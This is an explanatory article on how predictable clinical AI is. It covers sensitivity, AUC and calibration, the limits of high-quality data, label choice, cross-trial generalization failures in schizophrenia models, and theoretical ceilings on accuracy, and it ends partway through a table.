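# Predictability of clinical AI: what high-quality data can and cannot guarantee

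## What it means for a clinical AI to be predictable

Clinical AI is software trained on the records of past patients that gives clinicians information for treating new ones, such as a risk estimate, a reading of a scan or advice. Nearly all of it makes predictions. *Artificial intelligence and the limits of predictability in medicine* (Rosenthal and Sabuncu, 2025) counts diagnosis as prediction too, since a doctor infers a hidden disease from visible signs. How well the software predicts patients is a separate question from how well anyone can predict the software, though people often take a good answer to the first as an answer to both.

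### Three kinds of system

Risk scores are the oldest kind of clinical AI. The Epic Sepsis Model, from the health-records company Epic Systems, estimates a hospital patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Every 15 minutes it computes a score from 0 to 100 for each patient in the emergency department and on the wards. By Epic's count, 731 US hospitals were using the second version in August 2025. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested that version on 227,091 hospital encounters at four health systems.

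Google's mammography system examines breast X-rays and marks which women a screening service should call back. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of it on the mammograms of 115,973 women from five UK screening services. The system flagged 54.1% of the women with cancer, against 43.7% for the first human reader. Its rate was this low because the count included cancers that came to light up to 39 months after the X-ray. When the researchers counted only the cancers found by screening, the rate was 91.3%. The software and images were the same in both counts, so a detection rate means little without knowing which cancers it includes.

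Language models, the newest kind of clinical AI, read and write text. AI Consult, which runs inside the electronic records of a Kenyan clinic chain, comments on a clinician's notes during the visit. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinicians to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 patients. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of those whose clinicians did not, and the difference was not significant after adjustment. Free-text advice has no simple right answer to check against, so a panel of experts graded 1,000 of the tool's most urgent warnings. They rated 92% definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and about 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree.

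### How developers measure accuracy

To train a risk score or an image reader, a developer collects data on past patients whose outcomes are known. An algorithm then repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs come close to those outcomes. A flexible model can achieve this partly by memorizing the patients, which doesn't help with new ones. So the developer sets some patients aside before training and tests the finished model on them. This is called a held-out test, and its patients come from the same source as the training data.

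Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, work through the usual measures with a model called ADNEX, which estimates before surgery how likely an ovarian tumor is to be malignant. Their data come from 894 women who took no part in building the model. A common rule is to plan the more extensive operation when the estimated risk is 10% or higher. Under that rule the women divide like this:

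| | Malignant tumor | Benign tumor | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated risk 10% or higher | 414 | 164 | 578 |
| Estimated risk below 10% | 20 | 296 | 316 |
| Total | 434 | 460 | 894 |

Sensitivity, the share of women with cancer whom the model flags, is 95% (414 of 434). Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom it does not flag, is 64% (296 of 460). A doctor looking at a flagged patient wants the positive predictive value, the share of flagged women who have cancer, which is 72% (414 of 578). Accuracy, the share of all women whom the model classifies correctly, is 79%.

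All of these change if the surgeons change the threshold. With a threshold of 30%, fewer women would have needless surgery, but the model would miss more cancers. The area under the curve (AUC) doesn't depend on a threshold. If every woman who has cancer is paired with every woman who does not, the AUC is the share of pairs in which the woman with cancer has the higher estimated risk. For ADNEX, that was 91% of the 199,640 pairs here, an AUC of 0.91. Coin-flipping would give 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

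The AUC depends only on the order of the predicted risks. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing every ADNEX risk by 100 would leave the AUC unchanged, but a woman almost certain to have cancer would then show a risk below 1% and miss the operation she needs. Checking calibration, the agreement between predicted and observed risk, would reveal this error. In a well-calibrated model, about 20% of patients given a 20% risk have the event. ADNEX was somewhat miscalibrated, with 23% more cancers among the 894 women than it predicted.

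A hospital can't tell from a good AUC how many false alarms to expect, either. In the sepsis study, MetroHealth in Cleveland had the highest AUC, 0.92, and Oregon Health & Science University had 0.85. Wong and colleagues set the alert threshold at each site to catch 60% of sepsis cases. At those thresholds, one in five flagged encounters at MetroHealth involved sepsis, compared with about one in four in Oregon. A larger share of MetroHealth's alerts were false despite its higher AUC, largely because sepsis was less than a third as common there as in Oregon.

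### What predictability adds

Predictability is how well someone can say in advance how a system will perform and what errors it will make in use. An average success rate is not enough for this. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) gives the example of six self-driving cars that each succeed on 62.5% of journeys. One does worse as the road gets more winding, and another as the fog gets thicker. Two others fail in patches that have no simple relation to the road or weather. A passenger who knows the route can tell whether to get into the first car, but has little more than the 62.5% average to judge the last two.

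A system's "validity envelope", a term from the same paper, is the set of conditions under which one can expect it to work. A system with a known envelope can be useful even if it performs very poorly outside that envelope. For example, a hospital that knows its image reader fails on one make of scanner can send scans from those machines to a radiologist.

The idea has a mathematical form. Let *v* be 1 if the system turns out right on a case and 0 if it turns out wrong. Let *p* be somebody's forecast of *v*, made from what they know about the case beforehand, and let *S* be a penalty for bad forecasts, such as the squared error. Unpredictability is then the smallest average penalty that any forecaster in some family *F* can achieve:

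*Q* = min E[ *S*(*p*, *v*) ], with the minimum taken over all forecasts *p* in *F*.

If a system is right 70% of the time and its failures follow no known pattern, the best forecast is 0.7 for every case, and the average penalty, *Q*, is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. If somebody then finds a pattern in the failures, *Q* falls even though the system hasn't changed. Predictability therefore depends partly on who is predicting and what they know. A system that is always wrong has a *Q* of zero, so predictability alone is not desirable.

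Reliability ordinarily means performing well consistently. A system can be predictable without being reliable because, as *Artificial Intelligence Nomenclature Identified From Delphi Study on Key Issues* (2022) notes, "failing could be predictable". A model that is wrong about every infant is unreliable for infants but entirely predictable once pediatricians know this. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, instead treat predictability as one of four parts of reliability, along with consistency, robustness and safety. They define it more narrowly, as whether a system's stated confidence matches how often it succeeds. Many clinical tools give little indication of their confidence. A radiologist in Liège told Koshmanova, Kirkove and colleagues that "the software will never say that it doesn't know" (*Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI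 Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*, 2026).

Predictability concerns a model's future outputs, while explainability concerns the reasons for an output it has already produced. A heat map can show which part of an X-ray drove a model's reading without helping the doctor predict how the model will read the next one. A clinic that has tracked a model's errors for years may find it easy to forecast, even if nobody can interpret it. Older medical software, which followed rules written by people, was both explainable and predictable. In *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, Challen, Denny and colleagues (2019) credit those systems with predictable behavior. They warn that with an opaque X-ray model, a fault inherited from the training data may become apparent only after prolonged use.

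*Liability regimes in the age of AI* (2022) argues that a model can be unpredictable even if it is frozen, meaning that it no longer learns once in use, and that one main cause is training data that represent some kinds of case poorly. A frozen model will usually give the same output for the same scan every time, but nobody knows whether that output will be right for a scan unlike any in the training data.

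### Two models

Suppose a hospital can choose between two models that answer the same yes-or-no question. Model A is right 70% of the time, and its predicted risks are calibrated at every hospital and for every type of patient. Model B is right 95% of the time, but nobody can tell in advance where it will fail. For example, B could average 95% across twenty hospitals of equal size by being right 99% of the time in eighteen of them and 59% in the other two.

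A health ministry that had to pick one model for the whole country, and cared only about the total number of mistakes, should pick B. Among 1,000 patients spread evenly over the twenty hospitals, A makes 300 mistakes and B makes 50. B also does better on the formula for *Q*. A forecaster who said 0.95 for every one of B's cases would get an average penalty of about 0.05, compared with 0.21 for one who said 0.7 for every one of A's.

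A single hospital, by contrast, has a one-in-ten chance of being one of the two where B does worse than A, in which case its doctors would be acting on answers they believed to be right nineteen times in twenty. Rabanser and colleagues would choose a system whose failures people can anticipate over one that seldom fails but gives no warning when it does. That seems too strong as a general rule, because six times as many mistakes is a lot to accept in exchange for advance warning. It is much more plausible where a mistake does serious harm before anyone notices it.

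So we should ask which uses each model is safe for. Model A suits decisions that take a risk as their input, such as the 10% rule for ovarian surgery. That rule accepts up to nine needlessly extensive operations for each one that finds a cancer, which makes sense only if about one in ten patients given a 10% risk has cancer. Van Calster and colleagues note that when the predicted risks are wrong near the threshold, using a model can be worse than treating every patient the same way. Model A could also order a waiting list or pick out patients for a further test, but it should not make the final diagnosis, because three in ten of its answers are wrong.

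B is safe where someone competent checks its answers before acting on them, or where the hospital has first tested it on enough of its own patients to find out which group the hospital belongs to. In breast screening, radiologists can do the checking. In a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women, AI sorted mammograms for reading by one radiologist or two and helped them spot suspicious areas. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, found a sensitivity of 80.5% with the AI and 73.8% without, and a specificity of 98.5% in both groups. These results are for radiologists and software together, so they don't show that the software is safe to use alone. Running B unsupervised in a hospital that has never tested it would be risky, even if its average performance were good.

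Model A is an idealization, since calibration that holds everywhere is hard to achieve. Model B is more realistic. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a meta-analysis of work published from 2015 to 2025, reports a pooled AUC of about 0.89 for AI reading mammograms by itself. The 95% prediction interval, the range in which a new result would be expected to fall, runs from 0.73 to 0.96. Neither publication year nor study design accounted for the spread. A screening program that installs such a system could see an AUC near either end of that range.

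### The argument from good data

Many people would reply that the cure for a model like B is better data. Spelled out, the reasoning needs five premises:

1. Good data yields a model as accurate as one could wish.
2. Training on that data fixes how the model behaves.
3. Good average performance settles what the model's output is worth for a single patient.
4. The patients, equipment and practice met in use resemble those in the data.
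5. They stay that way.

The conclusion is that if the data behind a clinical AI are good enough, its behavior in use can be foreseen.

The first premise links data to accuracy and assumes that accuracy isn't limited by irreducible uncertainty, meaning variation in outcomes among patients who look identical in the recorded data. Without the second, two teams could train on the same records, get the same test score and still end up with models that behave differently at the bedside. The third applies a result about thousands of people to an individual patient. The fourth excludes distribution shift, which is any difference between the data a model was built and tested on and the data it receives in use. The fifth allows a hospital to rely next year on a test from this year.

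Hardly anyone asserts all five in a row. People assert a strong link between data and performance, and tend to assume the rest without stating it. *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine*, a review across several specialties, repeats the common saying that AI systems are only as good as the data they learn from. *Artificial intelligence in acute and critical care* describes the reliability of medical AI as "fundamentally dependent" on the quality of clinical data. *Advancing infection prevention and control through artificial intelligence* draws on 100 studies for its message that "data quality drives performance", and advises hospitals to get their data in order before they adopt a model. Taken literally, these statements mean that bad data makes for bad AI. The argument needs the converse, that good data makes for reliable AI, and it is easy to mistake one claim for the other.

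Lawmakers and regulators also link data quality to how a system performs. According to *Recital 67*, a paragraph in the preamble to the European Union's AI Act reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the purpose of high-quality data is to ensure that a high-risk system "performs as intended and safely". The Act's binding text, in the European Commission's *Article 10*, requires developers who train such systems to use data sets that meet set quality criteria. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) discussed data management at length in its 2025 draft guidance on AI in medical devices. FDA Law Blog's *AI May Make Your Device More Efficient* (2025) calls this unsurprising because the performance and behavior of these devices "rely heavily on the quality, quantity and diversity of data".

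*Understanding AI adoption in healthcare organisations* draws on interviews about adopting AI and identifies a broad expectation that these systems should stay dependable as clinical environments change. The study calls this "data robustness", a term that presents the whole expectation as a matter of data. Yet the people interviewed were already worried both about models trained on narrow data sets and about medical knowledge and patient populations changing after training.

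## What high-quality data guarantees and what it leaves open

People who call a medical dataset "high-quality" can mean at least six different things, and a dataset can do very well on some and badly on others.

| Part of data quality | What it requires | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Correct values | Entries match the patient | A nurse types a temperature of 37.0 °C as 370 |
| Completeness | Few entries are missing | Half the patients have no kidney test |
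| Consistent definitions | A term means the same thing everywhere | Two hospitals date the start of sepsis differently |
| Correct labels | The recorded outcome is the true one | A patient with a missed cancer appears as healthy |
| Coverage | The patients resemble those the model is for | A model for all ages has no data on children |
| Relevance | The data contain what the question is about | The records give the cost of care but not how ill people were |

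Software can catch many wrong values, such as a body temperature of 370 °C. Missing values are harder to handle because they are often missing for a reason. *Resilient Artificial Intelligence in Health* (Sáez, 2024) gives the example of COVID-19 patients who went into intensive care so quickly that they missed the usual blood tests on admission. For them, a missing result was a sign of severe disease, and replacing it with an average value would have made some of the sickest patients look typical.

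Inconsistent definitions cause problems when a model is used in a new setting. *Instability of the AUROC of Clinical Prediction Models*, by van Leeuwen, Steyerberg and colleagues, lists them with the mix of patients and the standard of care among the factors that affect how well a model separates high-risk from low-risk patients. Correct labels can also be hard to get when experts disagree about the same scan.

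A data manager can check most of this without knowing what the model is for, but coverage and relevance depend on how it will be used. Anadria, Dobbe and colleagues point out in *From Data-Driven to Purpose-Driven Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that hospitals collect much of their data for reporting, communication and billing. Developers often start from existing data and look for a problem to solve with them, which the paper compares to cooking with whatever is in the fridge.

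Data can lack relevant information even when every entry is correct. In a case Sáez describes, an emergency dispatcher takes a call about a 20-year-old student who is struggling to breathe. The triage software has no record of lung disease and rates the case as not life-threatening. She dies in the ambulance from a blood clot in her lungs. She had recently started taking oral contraceptives, which raise the risk of clots, but nobody had recorded this.

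### Good records of the wrong thing

The best-known failure of relevance concerns the label, the outcome a developer trains a model to predict. Many US health systems run programs that give patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. Each place in a program is expensive, so the health systems use commercial software to find the patients who need the help most. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million Americans a year.

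*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used product, using its scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at an academic hospital, along with their insurance claims and medical records. The software used a year of claims, but not race, to predict the cost of each patient's care the following year. The hospital automatically put patients forward for the program if their scores were in the top 3%.

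The algorithm predicted costs well for both Black and White patients. Among patients with scores in the top 5%, Black patients went on to cost an average of $35,541 and White patients $34,059. But at the score where automatic enrollment began, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Diagnoses are also an imperfect measure of illness because they depend partly on access to doctors, but blood tests and blood pressure readings showed the same gap.

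The two findings are consistent because care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than care for White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. A model that predicts spending accurately will therefore underestimate how ill Black patients are. When Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a version in which Black and White patients at the cutoff were equally sick, the Black share of automatically enrolled patients rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

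The researchers also trained new models on the hospital's own data, changing only the label. One predicted total cost, and another predicted how many chronic conditions would flare up. The two performed fairly similarly on held-out patients by the usual measures. The 3% of patients ranked highest by the cost model accounted for 16.5% of all spending, compared with 12.1% for the illness model's top 3%. But only 14.1% of the patients chosen by the cost model were Black, compared with 26.7% of those chosen by the illness model. Cleaner or more plentiful cost records would not have closed this gap, since they would only have made the model better at predicting cost.

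### What a good test guarantees

Good data does provide one firm guarantee, but it concerns the test of a model and not the model itself. Let *e* be the model's true error rate, the share of all patients in the population of use for whom it would be wrong. Let *ê* be the share it gets wrong among *n* test patients. If those patients are independent random draws from the population of use, an inequality that the statistician Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963 limits how far apart the two are likely to be:

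P( |*ê* − *e*| ≥ *t* ) ≤ 2 exp(−2*nt*²)

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 and solving for *t* gives the margin that holds with 95% confidence, *t* = √(ln 40 / 2*n*). For 10,000 patients, the margin is √(3.689 / 20,000), or about 0.0136. If a model is wrong on 8% of 10,000 test patients, its true error rate is very probably between 6.6% and 9.4%. With 1,000 patients the margin is 4.3 percentage points, and with 100 it is 13.6.

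This result holds for any disease and any kind of model, however complicated, but only if its conditions are met. The test cases must be independent, and 10,000 X-rays from 2,000 people are not 10,000 independent draws. The developer must also finish the model before looking at the test results. If a developer tries 400 versions on the same 10,000 patients and keeps the best one, its score may be high partly by luck, and the margin that covers all 400 versions is 2.2 points instead of 1.4.

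The inequality does not require *e* to be small. Diagnosing patients by coin toss has an error rate of 50%, and a test on 10,000 patients would measure that rate very accurately. The inequality also treats an error as a mismatch with the label in the data, so a model that predicts cost would pass a test on cost no matter how badly it ranked patients by illness.

Even a perfectly run test does not establish how well the model will perform in other populations, such as the patients of a hospital that supplied no test data. It also does not establish how well the model will perform in later years, since next year's patients are not sampled from this year's population.

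A model can also have a low overall error rate but fail badly in a subgroup. Suppose that 200 of the 10,000 test patients have a rare form of the disease and the model is wrong about all of them. That adds only two points to the overall error rate. The developer can test the 200 separately, but with so few patients the margin of error is 9.6 points. Finally, an error rate of 8% describes a group, so a doctor can't tell from it whether the model is wrong about a particular patient.

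### Five clean trials

Randomized trials are a good place to see how much can go wrong outside the test population, because their data are among the cleanest in medicine. Staff follow a written protocol, measure every patient on the same scales and record outcomes on schedule.

*Illusory generalizability of clinical prediction models* (Chekroud, Hawrilenko and colleagues, 2024) used data from five international trials of antipsychotic drugs for schizophrenia. One trial enrolled adults in their first episode of illness, two enrolled adults with chronic illness, one enrolled older adults and one enrolled teenagers. The researchers chose these trials because they were so comparable. All five randomly assigned patients to a drug or placebo, used the same symptom scale and measured symptoms again after four weeks. Even in these trials, only 1,513 of the 1,962 patients enrolled had the follow-up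 data needed.

The models predicted which patients would be in remission at four weeks, meaning that no core symptom was worse than mild. About a third of patients were in remission at that point. The models had 217 predictors, including age, psychiatric history, individual symptoms, blood and urine tests, and treatment. The main method was the elastic net, a form of regression that shrinks each predictor's weight toward zero to discourage memorizing the training data.

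Chekroud and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, for which guessing gives 0.50. They first tested each model on the same patients it had learned from. Next they used cross-validation, splitting a trial's patients into ten parts, training on nine and testing on the tenth, and repeating this until every part had been used for testing. Then they tested each model on the other four trials. Last, they pooled four trials for training and tested on the fifth.

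| Test patients | Mean balanced accuracy | Range | Results above chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The training patients themselves | 0.72 | 0.66 to 0.77 | 5 of 5 |
| Other patients in the same trial (cross-validation) | 0.60 | 0.56 to 0.67 | 3 of 5 |
| Patients in a different trial | 0.54 | 0.48 to 0.61 | 3 of 20 |
| Patients in the fifth trial, after training on four | 0.54 | 0.50 to 0.58 | 2 of 5 |

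The pattern was the same with other definitions of improvement and with a random forest, a second method that can pick up more complex relationships. Chekroud said in PsychiatryOnline's *Many AI-Guided Psychosis Prediction Tools Not Much Better Than Chance* (2024) that "a lot of these models are good at predicting the past". The same article reports that the models "failed to break 50%" in other trials. That is too harsh, since the average was 0.54, but nobody could base treatment on a model that does so little better than guessing.

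Two thirds of the total 0.18 fall in accuracy occurred within the models' own trials, when they were tested on patients they had not been trained on. The figure of 0.72 was never a fair estimate of performance on new patients. Even 0.60 may be slightly generous, because the researchers tried 400 settings of the elastic net and chose the best using the same cross-validation. The models were already weak there, and they lost more than half of their small advantage over chance when applied to another trial.

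Chekroud and colleagues suggest three explanations. The patients may have differed too much between trials, since a diagnosis of schizophrenia covers people at very different stages of illness. Those differences can't fully explain the result, because the models did little better between the most similar trials. The trials may also have lacked the right data, or enough of it. For instance, the analysis had no information on patients' social circumstances, which earlier research had linked to outcomes after a first psychosis.

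The remaining possibility is that outcomes depend on context, such as how a trial recruited its patients or delivered its treatment. These conditions are the same for everyone in a trial, so a model trained on one trial cannot learn their effect. If that was the problem here, it should be worse across ordinary clinics, because they differ from one another far more than five trials with the same corporate sponsor do.

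### Weak signals and too many predictors

Hieronymus, Hieronymus and colleagues (2025) argue in *Predicting Remission in Schizophrenia Using Machine Learning* that the result could have occurred even if the trials did not differ. They suspect the cause is the number of predictors, 217. When a model has many predictors and few patients, some useless predictors will match the outcome by chance. The model gives them weight, which makes its predictions for new patients less accurate. Past a certain point, adding predictors therefore makes the model's predictions worse, which statisticians call the peaking phenomenon.

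To test this, they took 18 placebo-controlled trials from the same archive, including Chekroud's five, with outcomes for 4,634 patients. They pooled the trials and randomly drew training and test groups of the same sizes as before, so that the groups would not differ systematically. With 33 predictors (30 symptom ratings, age, sex, and drug or placebo), the elastic net had a balanced accuracy of 0.58. The researchers then added 184 simulated predictors unrelated to the outcome, for a total of 217. The elastic net's balanced accuracy fell to 0.54, the same figure Chekroud and colleagues had found, and the random forest's fell from 0.61 to 0.53.

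This shows that too many predictors could have produced the result even if context had no effect, but not that they did. Real blood tests, unlike simulated noise, may carry some information, and Hieronymus and colleagues accept that differences between trials could have contributed. The individual trials are also too small to settle the matter. The trial of older adults had only 99 patients, which gives a Hoeffding margin of almost 14 points.

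Still, the reply seems to explain more of the evidence, including why most of the accuracy disappeared inside the trials. When Hieronymus and colleagues combined five methods, trained them on 17 trials and tested them on the remaining one, 16 of the 18 results were within the range expected from random splits. If context mattered a great deal, more results should have fallen outside that range.

With the 33 predictors, the combined model improved slowly as the number of training patients grew, from 0.60 with 384 patients to 0.63 with 4,384. On three further trials, which had no placebo group, the model trained on 4,384 patients reached 0.68. Hieronymus and colleagues call these results "far from being clinically useful". They also warn that the model may be relying on the trivial fact that patients who start close to the cutoff for remission are more likely to cross it.

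Their simulations suggest why progress is slow. The simulated data covered 1,600 patients, with 50 useful predictors among 450 useless ones. When each useful predictor had a correlation of 0.15 with the outcome, the elastic net achieved 93% of the theoretically possible performance. At a correlation of 0.05, it achieved 41%. Strong, simple relationships are easy to find even in small datasets, and psychiatrists have been looking for decades, so the variables trials usually collect probably have only weak or complicated links to recovery. If so, a model can have little to learn from these variables even when a trial records them perfectly.

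### When models do carry over

Some models have since done better. Coutts, Mena and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring generalizability and clinical utility in mental health care applications*, trained one model on each of two very different schizophrenia trials. The first trial had 594 people with established illness, and 30.5% were in remission after three months. The second had 323 Europeans in their first episode, and 67.8% were in remission after three months. The model trained on the first trial had a balanced accuracy of 69.0% on that trial and 63.5% on the second. The model trained on the second trial had a balanced accuracy of 62.4% on that trial and 65.7% on the first.

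These models used 91 predictors, including two cognitive tests. One of the tests, in which people match digits to symbols, was among the most important predictors in the model for established illness. This is some evidence that the right kind of data matters.

But the choice of label mattered again. Coutts and colleagues also trained models to predict whether a patient's symptoms would fall by at least 25%, another common definition of improvement. Those models performed poorly in both trials and did not generalize from one trial to the other. The patients and predictors were the same, so the quality of the records can't account for the difference.

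Models that performed well on average also did worse for some groups of patients. When the model for established illness was applied to first-episode patients, the average gap between predicted and observed risks grew from 16 to 23 percentage points. The first-episode model had a balanced accuracy of 75.0% for patients taking haloperidol and 53.5% for those taking quetiapine, but each of those groups had only about 60 people, so the two accuracy figures are imprecise.

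Outside psychiatry, the signal can be much stronger, and a model may keep most of its accuracy in a new trial. In *Comparing risk factors in severe COVID-19*, Jensen, Zargari Marandi and colleagues (2026) predicted which hospital patients would die within 28 days. They trained their model on 2,100 patients from one international trial, with 107 recorded characteristics as possible predictors. The AUC was 0.89 on held-out patients from that trial and 0.83 on 579 patients from another. Only 40 people died in the second trial, so the size of the drop is uncertain. The model clearly still worked, even though the first trial had fewer than two deaths per predictor, which raises the risk of a model memorizing its training data. It probably held up because age and the need for breathing support strongly predict death from COVID-19 everywhere.

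The same data can be good enough for one question but not for another. Chen, Aebersold and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning methods for estimating personalized treatment effects*, used two trials of aspirin after a stroke, each with about 20,000 patients. Their models predicted well which patients would die or end up dependent on others. The researchers then used 17 methods to estimate how much aspirin would help or harm each patient. This is harder because each patient either gets aspirin or doesn't, so nobody can observe the outcome under the other choice.

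Chen and colleagues checked the estimates by pairing treated and untreated patients with similar predicted benefit. They then compared these pairs and measured how often the pair with the larger observed effect also had the larger predicted effect. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance. In the International Stroke Trial, where the outcome was death or dependency after six months, one method scored 0.97 on its training patients and 0.49 on held-out patients from the same trial. None of the 17 methods scored above 0.53 on the held-out patients, even though a random split had made the training and held-out groups alike.

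One possible reason is that aspirin helps most stroke patients by about the same small amount, which would leave almost nothing for the methods to find, yet their estimates still varied widely. Other trials have given similarly unstable results. *Predictive Modeling of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects in RCTs*, a review of such analyses, describes two reports on the same trial of blood thinners. One found that some patients benefited more than others, and the other found no evidence of this. Chen and colleagues warn that if the benefit is much the same for everyone, withholding a drug from patients a model identifies as likely to be harmed would lead to worse results than treating everyone.

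## The ceiling on accuracy when the data are good

Good data does not always yield a model as accurate as one could wish, contrary to the first premise of the argument from good data. Suppose a hospital has complete and correct records on 1,000 patients who look identical in them, with the same age, diagnoses and test results. Over the next year, 200 of the patients have a stroke. A model that uses only the records must give all 1,000 the same prediction. Predicting "no stroke" would be wrong for 200 patients, and predicting "stroke" would be wrong for 800. The most useful prediction it can give is a 20% risk for each patient.

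That 20% is the true risk, *r*, the share of patients with a given set of recorded values who have the outcome. The uncertainty that remains when a model's estimate of *r* is exact is called irreducible uncertainty. With records on a million more patients, we could estimate the 20% more precisely, but we still could not tell which of the 1,000 will have strokes.

### Splitting the error in two

Let *Y* be 1 if a patient has the outcome and 0 if not, and let *p* be the model's predicted risk. The average of (*Y* − *p*)² is a common measure of error, known as the Brier score. To see where the error comes from, write *Y* − *p* as (*Y* − *r*) − (*p* − *r*) and square it:

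(*Y* − *p*)² = (*Y* − *r*)² + (*p* − *r*)² − 2(*Y* − *r*)(*p* − *r*)

Among patients who look identical, *p* and *r* are constant and *Y* averages *r*, so the last term averages zero. In the same group, a share *r* of patients contributes (1 − *r*)² to the first term and a share 1 − *r* contributes *r*², which averages out at *r*(1 − *r*). Taking the average over all patients gives

E[(*Y* − *p*)²] = E[*r*(1 − *r*)] + E[(*p* − *r*)²]

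Nakatani and Hashimoto (2026), in *Brier-UDAM for Paired Prediction-Rule Comparisons*, call the first part irreducible uncertainty and the second structural prediction error. Only the second depends on the model's prediction *p*. For the stroke patients, the irreducible uncertainty is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. If a model trained on too few patients gives them a risk of 30%, the structural prediction error is (0.3 − 0.2)² = 0.01 and the total is 0.17. More training data can move the prediction toward 20% and the total toward 0.16, but it can't bring the total below 0.16.

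### What a perfect model scores

A perfect model would predict every patient's true risk. Suppose the true risks are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, so that as many patients are near 3% as near 50% or 97%. Half of all patients would then have the outcome.

The model's squared error is the average of *r*(1 − *r*) for *r* between 0 and 1, which is 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6. Giving everybody a risk of 50% would give an error of 1/4, so knowing the risks perfectly removes only a third of the error.

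For a yes-or-no answer, the best rule is to say "yes" when the risk *r* is above 50%. The model is then wrong with probability *r* or 1 − *r*, whichever is smaller. Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration*, use the average of this probability as the lowest error rate any model can reach. Here the average is 1/4, so the best possible accuracy is 75%.

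The AUC takes one more step. Patients at risk *r* have the outcome in proportion to *r*, so the density of risks is 2*r* among patients with the outcome and 2(1 − *r*) among those without. Pick a patient without the outcome whose risk is *s*. The share of patients with the outcome who have a higher risk is the integral of 2*r* from *s* to 1, or 1 − *s*². Averaging over all patients without the outcome gives

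AUC = ∫ 2(1 − *s*)(1 − *s*²) d*s* = 2(1 − 1/2 − 1/3 + 1/4) = 5/6 ≈ 0.83, with *s* running from 0 to 1.

No other score can beat this, because ranking patients by their true risk gives the highest possible AUC, as Li and Engelhard (2026) explain in *Extending ROC Analysis to Uncertainty-Aware Risk Prediction with an Interval-Based AUC (iAUC)*. The developer could not supply a better algorithm, although a hospital that saw an accuracy of 75% and an AUC of 0.83 might well ask for one.

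Real risks are rarely spread so evenly, and the ceiling depends on how much they differ. In *Interpretation of the Area Under the ROC Curve for Risk Prediction Models*, Stern (2021) calculates the ceiling for two cases in which the risks span only two percentage points. A perfect model has an AUC of 0.668 if the risks run from 0 to 2%, but only 0.507, barely better than chance, if they run from 49% to 51%.

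### Diagnosing the present and forecasting the future

Ceilings tend to be higher for diagnosing a disease than for forecasting one. *Risk Predictions*, a textbook chapter from the University of California, San Francisco, explains why using a dial with a spinning needle and a red sector. If the needle stops in the red, the patient gets the disease. Diagnosis means finding out where the needle has already stopped, whereas a forecast is made before it spins, when one can know at most the size of the red sector. The chapter puts the maximum AUC at 1 for diagnosis and "almost always" below 1 for prediction.

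A maximum of 1 assumes a conclusive test, such as examining the tissue. A model that reads X-rays has a lower ceiling if some tumors don't show up on them. A disease that is already present has usually left traces that a better test could find, but next year's stroke may depend on an infection the patient hasn't caught yet. Rosenthal and Sabuncu add that some biological processes, such as the mutations by which tumors evolve, may be inherently random, and that errors compound as forecasts reach further ahead. They compare this with weather forecasting, where even the best models can't reliably predict high-impact events more than two weeks ahead.

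This difference probably helps explain why Google's mammography system had a much lower detection rate when the count included cancers found long after the X-ray. Some of those cancers may have been invisible on the day of the X-ray, or may not have existed yet.

### Estimating the ceiling from real records

With real patients, nobody observes *r*. Chowdhury, Jahan and colleagues (2026), in *The Ceiling Is in the Channel*, try to estimate the ceiling anyway, using balanced accuracy. Any yes-or-no model flags some group of patients, and averaging its sensitivity and specificity gives

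balanced accuracy = ½ + ½ × (share flagged among those with the outcome − share flagged among those without)

The best model flags the group for which the difference in brackets is largest. Mathematicians call this largest difference the total-variation distance, TV. It is 0 if patients with and without the outcome look the same in the records, and 1 if their records never overlap. The ceiling is therefore

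best balanced accuracy = ½(1 + TV)

In the example where risks are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, flagging everyone above 50% catches three quarters of the patients with the outcome and one quarter of those without. The difference between these fractions is the TV, 1/2, which gives a ceiling of 0.75. The same ceiling applies to every algorithm, including the largest neural network, because each can use only the recorded variables.

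To estimate the ceiling, Chowdhury and colleagues use cross-validation, so that every patient gets a prediction from a model that was not trained on their data. They convert each prediction to what it would be if half of all patients had the outcome. If the converted prediction is 0.9, answering "yes" should be right 90% of the time, and if it is 0.2, answering "no" should be right 80% of the time. The estimated ceiling is the average of these percentages, with the two outcome groups counting equally.

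The researchers check the estimate in two ways. In one, they shuffle the outcomes among the patients, which makes the true ceiling 0.5, so an estimate above 0.5 shows that the method overestimates the ceiling. In the other, they refit the model on a quarter, a half, three quarters and all of the training data. If the estimate is still rising when they use all the data, they report it as a lower bound.

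| Outcome and data | Records | Estimated ceiling | Best model | Excess over 0.5 after shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readmission within 30 days, US hospital patients with diabetes | 99,343 | 0.6225 | 0.6223 | 0.0147 |
| Diabetes, from a 2015 US telephone survey | 253,680 | 0.7522 | 0.7518 | 0.0045 |
| High long-term blood sugar, from NHANES, a US survey with physical examinations | 10,219 | 0.7623 | 0.7541 | 0.0309 |

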